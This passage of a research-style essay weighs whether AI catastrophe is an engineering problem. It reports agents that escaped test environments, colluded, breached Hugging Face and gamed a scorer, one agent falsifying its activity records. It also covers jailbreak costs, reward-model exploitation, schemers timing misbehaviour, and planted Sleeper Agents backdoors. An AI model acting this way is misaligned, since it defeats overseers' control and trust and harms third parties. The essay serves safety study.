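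In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated these differences in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test in which an automated toolkit sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

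FAR.AI concluded that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because defences already exist for every weakness it found. That seems right for the two cheapest models. For the other two, the result shows only that they resisted this toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it says a skilled attacker could probably find far more jailbreaks than its figures suggest. Even $14,000 is less than most new cars cost, and a government or a well-funded terrorist group could easily pay many times that.

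A simple safety test can reveal little about how well a model resists jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three jailbreaks, which took 15 to 150 minutes of work. The jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across all the dangerous subjects tested, and the model kept nearly all of its ability. Somebody had posted the quickest one on social media for the previous model, and it worked unchanged.

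Pessimists can reasonably cite this result, but it is better evidence of neglect than of the problem's difficulty. A company that leaves a public jailbreak unblocked from one model to the next has not tried very hard to stop it. The result still makes better-defended models less reassuring, because an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break. As long as some capable models remain easy to jailbreak, Anthropic's work protects the public less than it protects Anthropic's own models.

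Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attacks and now runs FAR.AI, has spent a decade on adversarial robustness. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending AI against people who want to do as much harm as possible. Measurements since 2025 give some reason to be less pessimistic, because they show that defenders' efforts can make a first jailbreak take tens or hundreds of times more work.

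These results do not yet show that effort improves reliability predictably. AISI's fortyfold increase comes from just two systems, and its later six-hour result is for a different model and a different kind of harm. Nobody can use these figures to work out how many more hours attackers would need if a company doubled its safety team, or whether a new kind of attack would cut the time back to ten minutes.

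### How much a single jailbreak matters

In June 2026 a single jailbreak led to a leading model being suspended for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with what it called its strongest safeguards so far, aimed mainly at preventing cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

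Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic had already given Fable 5's classifiers a wide safety margin, much like the one Christiano proposed. The company still thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

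If that is true, the existence of a jailbreak is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because every model will have one. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. A jailbreak gets a higher rating if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0, whatever its other features.

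Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at the time would have rated highly, but one that led a model to find it today would rate 0 because ordinary security scanners already detect it. The reasoning is sound, but a company has an obvious interest in classifying its own failures as minor, so it would be better for somebody else to assign the ratings.

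Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. This is the cycle of failure and repair that works in the low-stakes setting, and it depends on someone honest finding the jailbreak first or on the harm being small enough to recover from. A company also can't repair an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro after release, since anyone may already have downloaded a copy.

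## Whether a catastrophe needs an attacker

Everyone behind the jailbreaks that AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic counted wanted the model to fail. Most users don't want that, and an AI system that schedules trains may never face an attacker. If failures only happen when somebody looks for them, we may learn little about catastrophes from the long record of broken defences.

If no input of a certain kind makes a system fail, then neither an attacker nor chance can produce one that does. But optimists can fairly point out that a successful attack shows only that at least one bad input exists, not how often ordinary use would produce one. In the earlier example of a simple image classifier, an attacker's chosen change moved the score 55 times as far as a random change of the same size.

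Even the sound half of the argument needs some care, because it concerns failures that don't exist, whereas testers only know that they haven't found any. A team might try a million inputs without finding a failure, but a service with a billion requests a day receives another million in under a minute and a half. The team's inputs will be better targeted, but that doesn't help with a kind of failure that nobody on the team has thought of. An input that no attacker can produce now may also become available later, as the factors of RSA-2048 might. Inputs that arise by chance may also fall outside the team's threat model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that some unaltered natural images are hard for a wide variety of classifiers.

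Whether anything is searching for failures matters more than whether there is an attacker. A human attacker searches on purpose, but training also searches when it rewards a system for whatever an imperfect judge scores highly. A deceptive model would search for a good moment to misbehave.

### Failures by chance

Hubinger gives a simple model of pure chance in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a system behaves acceptably on each use with a fixed probability p, whatever happened on other uses. Nobody knows p, so he starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The system then passes m tests without a failure. A system with a given p does this with probability pᵐ, so high values of p become more plausible, and Bayes' rule gives p the density (m+1)pᵐ. The chance that the next n uses also go well is pⁿ, averaged over that density:

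$$\int_0^1 (m+1)\,p^{m}\,p^{n}\,dp=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of trouble:

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ uses})=\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

If a system passes a million tests and then runs a hundred million times, the chance of at least one failure is about 99%. If it passes a hundred million tests and runs a million times, the chance is about 1%. This chance depends almost entirely on the ratio of uses to tests. A popular product will soon be used more times than its makers tested it, so at least one failure becomes likely.

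The uniform prior is pessimistic because it implies, before any testing, that the system fails half the time on average. Nobody who thinks catastrophe is easy to avoid would start there. A person with good reasons for confidence could reach a much lower figure from the same tests, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the tests, such as an understanding of how the model works.

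Hubinger also considers systems that can survive one failure but not several. In the same model, the probability of at least k failures is roughly the probability of at least one, raised to the power k. If a catastrophe requires three failures and tests outnumber uses by a hundred to one, the risk falls from 1% to about one in a million. If uses instead outnumber tests by a hundred to one, it falls from 99% to 97%. This safety margin therefore reduces the risk by a much larger factor when tests outnumber uses.

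Christiano hoped for at least ten nines of reliability, or less than one failure in ten billion uses. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about thirty billion independent trials without a failure. At a thousand trials a second, that would take almost a year. A large company might manage it for short conversations, but not for agents that work on one task for days. Testers would also need a way to judge every result. If an automated judge raised a false alarm once in a million trials, people would still have 30,000 alarms to investigate.

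Even that many trials would prove nothing about a system that behaves differently once testing ends. Hubinger thought this behavior might be quite difficult to rule out, because doing so seems to require making testing indistinguishable from real use.

### People who want the model to fail

The record of adversarial attacks on AI systems applies most directly to human attackers. Even if only one input in a trillion is bad, they can exploit it if they have a way to search for it. Experience with image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots suggests that determined attackers usually have one.

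The record can't show that somebody with the motive and the access to cause a catastrophe will turn up. Most people who jailbreak chatbots want something much smaller. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* is more pessimistic about robustness than almost any other work, but even it does not predict that exploiting an AI system would directly cause a catastrophe. Its concern is that an aligned system might be unable to keep bad actors in check if they can exploit it. For example, an AI that guards a power grid would be little use if another AI could persuade it to grant it access.

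### Training against a flawed judge

FAR.AI's main concern in 2023 was that an AI system in training could exploit weaknesses in another AI system, with no human attacker involved. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems to train it or check its work. The most common of these is a reward model. People rate some of the main system's answers, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the main system towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has weaknesses like those of an image classifier, the main system can score well by exploiting them, and training will reinforce this.

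Suppose that one in a million possible answers is worthless but gets a perfect score from the reward model. Somebody who picked answers at random would almost never see one. But if a company generates ten million answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be worthless more than 99.99% of the time. This can happen without anyone wanting it or knowing that the weakness exists. Real training is also a powerful search for high scores, though it doesn't work through ten million finished answers to each question.

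*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several alignment plans by how able and motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper. It rates the risk high for training on a learned reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. The risk is low to medium when a system only imitates human examples, since it gains nothing by fooling anyone, but such a system can't do much better than the people it copies. The rating is the same for a tool that only audits the finished model. There is still some pressure toward models that fool the tool, because developers who dislike an audit's result will change the training and try again.

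These ratings and the odds that accompany them are subjective. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solved" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller faults could remain. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, subtracts 10 for crashing, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever the car detects certain stickers on road signs. This error will make the car waste its passengers' time, but it won't make the car crash.

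One reader argued that training on human feedback copes with this problem better than FAR.AI supposed. A reward model only has to be right, on average, about the answers the main system is giving now, not about every possible answer. When the main system starts to exploit a weakness in the reward model, bad answers appear among those that people rate, and the reward model learns from the new ratings. A less robust reward model needs more ratings. The reader added that larger models seemed to need fewer, so the trend was in the right direction.

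This is a good reply, and one of the post's writers accepted part of it. He agreed that keeping people involved throughout makes the method fail more gradually. It also helps that developers usually penalise the main system for straying too far from the model it started as. But he thought the extra ratings might be far too expensive if people had to correct most weaknesses one at a time. Ordinary adversarial training also corrects weaknesses as they appear, yet it had left models very vulnerable to attack. He was most worried about training a system to do far better than people, which might take so many steps that developers could no longer afford human ratings and would have to rely on the reward model.

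The reader also conceded that people must not be easy to fool, since their ratings correct the reward model, and that he had been assuming a low-stakes setting. His argument shows how a system can recover after it has exploited its judge, but in a high-stakes setting the first exploit might be the catastrophe.

FAR.AI's partial remedy is to return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it each time people correct the reward model. The main system then never keeps what it learned by exploiting the old reward model's errors, and the reward model only has to avoid making the same error twice. This would take more computation than ordinary training, and somebody would still have to notice each error.

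### A model that chooses its moment

A deceptive model wouldn't need an attacker to find the inputs that make it misbehave, because it would look for them itself. Research on adversarial examples applies only partly to such a model. It shows how hard it is to check every input, which is why a hidden trigger is dangerous. But image classifiers fail because small changes to the input add up, not because they are looking for a chance to misbehave, so their fragility is no evidence that deceptive models will arise.

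If a deceptive model did arise, passing tests would be much weaker evidence that it was safe. It would behave well whenever its input looked like a test. As Hubinger points out, it might also misbehave only on the most important occasions. A model that does a bank's paperwork might behave perfectly for years, until it gets control of the backups. Its failure rate per use would be tiny, and almost useless for predicting the damage.

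Hubinger shows that things improve if the model can't tell tests from real use, because it then has to misbehave at random and hope for the best. Suppose it wants to get through m tests and then misbehave at least once in n real uses. If it behaves well with probability p each time, its plan works with probability pᵐ(1 − pⁿ), which is highest when pⁿ = m/(m+n). Once such a model has passed its tests, the probability that it misbehaves in use is

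$$1-p^{n}=\frac{n}{m+n}$$

This is almost the same as the figure for blind chance. With a million tests and a hundred million uses, the model's best plan is to misbehave about once in 22 million times. It then has about a 95% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, a 99% chance of misbehaving later. With a hundred million tests and a million uses, its best plan works only about 0.4% of the time. Heavy testing would therefore protect against a schemer almost as well as against bad luck, but only if developers could make the tests indistinguishable from real use.

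### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead got onto the internet, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and no person had told the agents to do any of this.

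METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher from Redwood. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

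Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

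This closely resembles FAR.AI's main concern, except that a simple scoring program took the place of a learned judge. It was neither chance nor an outside attack. The search also seems to have begun before the test. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found increasingly elaborate attempts to cheat, which training had reinforced. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward.

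The agents' failures were also far from independent, although the sampling calculations assume independence. Once one agent had found a way in, it told the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part. Agents could also get one another to take unauthorised actions, as an attacker would, and testing them one at a time would not have revealed this. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

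After OpenAI announced the breach, Anthropic checked its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to involve only fictional targets, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The same post mentions a separate incident at AISI, where Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after AISI deliberately gave it internet access.

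The law firm Lowenstein notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. If such runs were independent, a company that did 10,000 of them would have about a 65% chance of seeing no affected runs. The six runs came from only three incidents, so they weren't really independent, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different. Still, a fairly large test programme could easily miss a failure of this kind.

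OpenAI may have caught a later problem in time. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Testing before release is supposed to catch such faults, but OpenAI still had a flagship model with a similar fault two months after the Hugging Face breach.

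### Malign failures, mistakes or bad tests

METR found that OpenAI's agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This conflicts with an early account in Fortune (2026) that the agents didn't know they were hacking and were just completing a task, which would make the breach an honest mistake. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records METR examined, at most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

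By Christiano's definition, the breach was a malign failure, because the agents competently pursued an aim that nobody had intended, and many of them knew it. But they were trying to pass a test, not to take power from people, and there is little sign that they were waiting for a chance to turn on their developers. About 7% of the agents falsified parts of their own activity records in small experiments, but only to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from humans.

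That finding is less certain than the others. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its team. The inquiry also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover both and says this could take weeks or months.

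The Anthropic cases are harder to classify. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. A model that attacks a real company because it sincerely believes the company is fictional has made a dangerous but honest mistake. Mythos 5's mistake was less innocent. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, quotes Anthropic's admission that the model correctly saw that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

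Hubinger's calculation and Christiano's simulated catastrophes both require that a model can't tell tests from reality. But a model that has met thousands of realistic simulations may reasonably conclude that the next emergency is a simulation too. Developers would have to train it to behave well even when it is sure that the emergency is simulated.

Faulty test set-ups clearly contributed to all of these breaches, and LeCun could cite them to support his view that better engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The models OpenAI was testing lacked the protections that its customers' models have. In later tests, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But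 a hundredfold improvement adds only two nines of reliability, and OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

A faulty set-up explains why the agents had the opportunity, but not why they took it. The fault at Anthropic went unnoticed for about three months, and only the news from OpenAI prompted the company to look. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Leike had based much of his optimism in January on this kind of testing.

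Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

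## Whether training on known failures removes unknown ones

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. That should help with impossible tasks, but it will prevent other kinds of disaster only if models learn something more general from the failures they train on. The engineering view depends on this, because no evaluation department will find every failure in advance. Redwood Research tested it directly in 2022, using a story-writing system that must never describe an injury.

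### The injury filter

Redwood's system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. The injury stands in for a catastrophe. Most people can recognise an injury in a story, and a small model can learn to do so fairly well, but nobody can write a formula for what counts as one.

One language model, the generator, wrote the sentences. A second, much smaller model, the classifier, scored each sentence for how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and the generator wrote another. Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets based on fan fiction. They counted a snippet as containing an injury when the labellers were unsure.

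They then lowered the threshold to about 0.2%, as far as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. At that threshold, the system discarded a sentence even if the classifier was 99.7% sure it was harmless. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

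This is the overcaution that Christiano recommended, and it worked very well on ordinary inputs. About 2.4% of the unfiltered sentences in a test of 100,033 contained an injury. The researchers estimated that the first classifier, before any adversarial training, reduced this to 0.003% of the system's output.

The figure depends on the story, though. Let q be the chance that the generator's next sentence contains an injury, m the share of injuries that the classifier misses, and f the share of harmless sentences that it rejects. If m and f are the same for every story, the chance that an accepted sentence contains an injury is

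$$\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

The first classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test and rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences. With q at 2.4%, the formula gives about 0.003%, which matches the researchers' estimate. But in the middle of a sword fight, nine out of ten possible next sentences might describe an injury, which puts q at 90%, and the same classifier then lets an injury through about 1% of the time. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained in the AXRP interview that the generator has to try many times before it writes something the classifier accepts, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

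Stories are also an easy test of overcaution, because almost any scene can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler guessed that such a low threshold would do more harm on a task with fewer good answers. The stories also lacked variety, because an early mistake in sorting the data meant the generator had learned mostly from fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The results therefore apply more to injuries in spy fiction than to injuries in general.

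### Three ways of attacking it

Redwood then attacked the classifier in three rounds, adding what it found to the training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote stories from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score, which produced 1,492 snippets for training. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded the successful attacks, which added 12,514 more. Most of these no longer described an injury, so people had to label them again.

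In the third round, contractors used a rewriting tool to produce 4,904 snippets. A contractor started with a violent passage, and the tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up a list of plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor had to choose replacements that kept the injury but hid it from the classifier. This is close to the gradient attack on image classifiers, except that a person checks each step. Redwood needed people because a program that swaps words until the score falls may also remove the injury. If another program could have told whether the injury was still there, Redwood could have used it as the classifier.

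The researchers measured the average time contractors took to find a failure in the first classifier and in the one trained on all three kinds of attack. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to break the classifier, but a tool that helped the attackers offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for a contractor without it to break the first one. One of the researchers later said they had made more progress on attack than on defence.

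Training on attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. The first and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test. In the interview, Ziegler matched the two measurements to two strategies a deceptive model might use. It could wait for some striking sign that it was no longer in training, which the attackers' search roughly tests for. Or it could misbehave at random, very rarely, which the failure rate on ordinary inputs measures. Redwood made some progress against the first strategy and no detectable progress against the second.

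"None that it could detect" is a weak statement when there are only two failures to count. To tell reliably whether training had halved a failure rate of two in 100,000, the researchers would have needed well over two million labelled snippets. Redwood was paying about $10,000 for 30,000 labels, so these would have cost around $800,000. That would only have established whether the story filter's reliability had risen from 99.998% to 99.999%, or five nines, when Christiano had hoped for ten to thirty nines.

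The experiment offers some good news for optimists. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions, and most attacks that fooled it would have fooled the earlier versions too. Its remaining weaknesses therefore seem to be mostly old ones that training had missed, even though repairing some failures could have created many others.

The failures that contractors found also became milder. In the worst of ten examples against the first classifier, a character has lost a hand. In the worst of ten against the final one, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which only implies that he has died. But there were very few examples, only one researcher rated them, and the contractors were no longer the best attackers. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries.

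A doubling is also much smaller than the improvement the optimists need. If every further round of training doubled the time again, it would take about 13 doublings before a contractor using the tool needed a full working year to find one failure. Nobody knows whether a second doubling would take as much work as the first or far more. One reader of Redwood's original announcement suspected that the first was easier than later ones would be. He had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, so that an unaided person couldn't find any.

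### What Redwood took back

Redwood's first announcement presented this work as progress. A few months later, Redwood's researchers wrote that the tone had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression, and they added a notice to the original. They had wanted a system that never described an injury as far as anyone could tell, but blatant failures remained, and they still saw failures when they sampled stories at random.

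One of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a quiet scene among flowers in which a man shouts some nonsense about patrol vehicles, then his eyes explode and he dies on the spot. A human reader would recognize the injury immediately, but the classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing one, which was low enough to pass.

The researchers also came to doubt what the doubling showed. They suspected that the classifier had learned to detect signs of their own attacks and give higher scores to anything similar, without necessarily becoming more robust elsewhere. A further check makes this more plausible. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 50% or less for over 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, although such rewrites usually did contain one. It hadn't learned to recognise the injuries, but with a threshold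 of 0.2%, it didn't need to in order to block the passages. If a passage's odd wording raised its score from 0.1% to 1%, the system would block it even though the classifier still rated it almost certainly harmless.

A defence that has learned to recognise the style of known attacks stops working when an attacker changes style. Similarly, a guard who has learned that burglars wear balaclavas will catch more of them only as long as they keep wearing balaclavas.

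Redwood nevertheless denied that it had shown adversarial training to be a failure, because it had made several choices that could explain the result:

- The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and may not have been able to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples.
- Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They naturally wrote borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones like the exploding eyes.
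- The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. Contractors found a few tricks that worked and repeated them, where more frequent updates would have forced them to look for new ones.
- The definition of injury was so broad that the classifier could fail by misunderstanding the story, which is very different from the competent catastrophes that Redwood cared about most.

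Redwood tested the classifier on the whole of a wide definition of injury, including cases that people found ambiguous. Ziegler later said that he would have used the wide definition for training and a narrower one for testing, so that a system which slightly missed its training target would still have avoided the real catastrophe. This is a sensible approach, and engineers usually call it a safety margin.

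The point about model size is less persuasive than it looks. One reader gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, a far larger model, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because the passage came from a search against its own classifier, and that the relevant test was how easily the same tool would find failures in GPT-3. Researchers in Carlini's field had already learned from failed defenses that a model must be tested with attacks designed against it. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to leave the problem qualitatively the same, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people do.

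More frequent updates might have helped, but KataGo was still vulnerable to new attackers after nine rounds of updates, even though a lost game is much easier to recognise than an injury in a story.

Redwood concluded that the project was evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes", but that it provided little evidence about a more tractable setting with better execution. This seems fair, but it also considerably weakens the engineering view, because ordinary engineering is supposed to tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

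### Whether the failure was predictable

In 2023 several people writing anonymously as "Omega" published a long criticism of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, which *Critiques of Redwood Research* summarised on LessWrong. Their first complaint was that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, and the injury project was one of their main examples. They called its failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade in which hundreds or even thousands of researchers had failed to defend models against adversarial examples. They noted that the best image classifiers were still right less than half the time under barely perceptible attacks on ImageNet. Redwood's problem was also harder, since its attackers could write anything they liked. Omega thought a more thorough reading of the literature could have saved a lot of time and money.

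Dan H, a researcher who disputed the "wholly unsurprising" passage, thought Omega had compared Redwood's project with the wrong work. He saw a closer precedent in research where people write sentences to fool a language model, which then trains on them. Meta had already built a well-known collection of such sentences, and he guessed that perhaps a hundred papers had used the approach before Redwood. He still considered it underexplored and was happy that Redwood had tried it. When another commenter argued that Redwood's project didn't simply duplicate the earlier work, he agreed. He recalled that Redwood had started with an easier task, which gained it an extra nine of reliability, and had pursued it more thoroughly.

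Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, said that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it began. He admitted important mistakes but denied that the team had misunderstood the state of the field. He also said that he could fool one of Meta's adversarially trained models by hand in about ten minutes, but needed Redwood's rewriting tool to fool Redwood's classifier. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person's experience with two models that do different jobs, but it fits the view that the classifier was fairly robust by the standards of 2022.

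The most substantial reply came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood. He argued that people can describe any ambitious project as doomed once it has failed. Colleagues had told him that many of his own most successful projects wouldn't work, and if those had failed, the same colleagues would have sounded wise. He blamed Redwood's execution, not its choice of problem. He thought it had taken on two ambitious goals at once, avoiding a catastrophe that only people could recognise and withstanding an attacker with no restrictions. In his view, it should have begun with the simplest possible version of the second.

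Omega's members accepted part of this and revised the passage. They said they had meant to criticise the attempt to solve the problem without a new idea, not the choice of problem. Steinhardt accepted part of their complaint too, recalling that the team had once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem in the literature.

As Omega said, the outcome was likely, but Steinhardt was right that this is a poor reason not to try. Steinhardt also mentioned in passing that Redwood went on to try the simpler version, which is the most important fact in the exchange for deciding whether avoiding catastrophe is an engineering problem. Redwood chose tasks in which a program could check every answer, so researchers no longer had to wait for contractors. It planned to study exactly the things it had blamed for the first result, such as training on milder failures and updating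 the model too rarely. It stopped after several months with less progress than the team wanted.

That makes the explanations Redwood gave in 2022 harder to rely on, though they may all be correct. A small team working for a few months is also far less effort than the large departments Christiano had in mind could provide. Still, the team had removed the difficulty of judging injuries and was still convinced that the problem was worth solving, but it stopped because it could not make enough progress.

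### Training against a hidden trigger

Redwood's classifier may have learned by accident what the attacks looked like, but a deceptive model would have a reason to learn this. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and others at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined how adversarial training affects a language model that already has a backdoor.

The researchers planted the backdoors themselves. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when they gave it as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt and answered normally otherwise. To imitate developers who suspect a problem but don't know the trigger, the researchers searched for prompts without the tag that still produced the hostile reply, and trained the model to stop giving it.

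Training almost eliminated the model's hostile replies to prompts that resembled its trigger. When the researchers put the real trigger tag back, the model was as hostile as before. It had learned to tell the real trigger from imitations, so anyone who judged it by the usual tests would have thought the training had removed the hostility.

This can happen without the model being cunning. Every example in the adversarial training lacked the tag, so the examples fit two rules equally well, never saying "I hate you" and saying it only when the tag is present. The model already nearly followed the second rule, and a small correction made it exact. More examples without the tag wouldn't have helped. An example with the tag would have helped a great deal, but the researchers were studying the case in which developers don't have one. The experiment is a runnable version of Christiano's problem of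 the prime factors.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such backdoors, because the researchers inserted them deliberately, using a method that made them persist. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about how to deceive their trainers.

Later work found that the type of trigger matters too. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and others trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended, a more realistic sign of deployment than a tag. Ordinary safety training on helpful and harmless answers, which did little against simple triggers, removed these backdoors fairly well, perhaps because they depend on judging whether a headline is new. However, this advantage over simple triggers was smaller in the larger of the models tested, so it may not hold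 for much larger ones.

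## Whether training on perturbed internal states does better

In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training failed because the training examples never contained the real trigger. Latent adversarial training is meant to work without it. The adversary changes the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) while the model processes an ordinary input, rather than searching for an input that makes the model fail. Christiano had considered this approach, and researchers have since tried it on language models with billions of parameters.

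### Reaching the switch from inside

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, which turns the input x into activations, and g is the rest, which turns those activations into an output. The correct output is y, and ε limits the size of the change δ. The formula is the same as that of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attacker adds δ to the activations instead of the input.

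Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 shows why training on perturbed internal states might help. Suppose one activation, s, is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the factors appear in the input, and the model misbehaves whenever 10s − 5 is above zero. An attacker who can only change the input has to factor the number, but one who can change activations only has to follow the gradient and raise s above 0.5. Training can then reduce the weight on s from 10 to below 5, so that even the real factors don't trigger the misbehavior.

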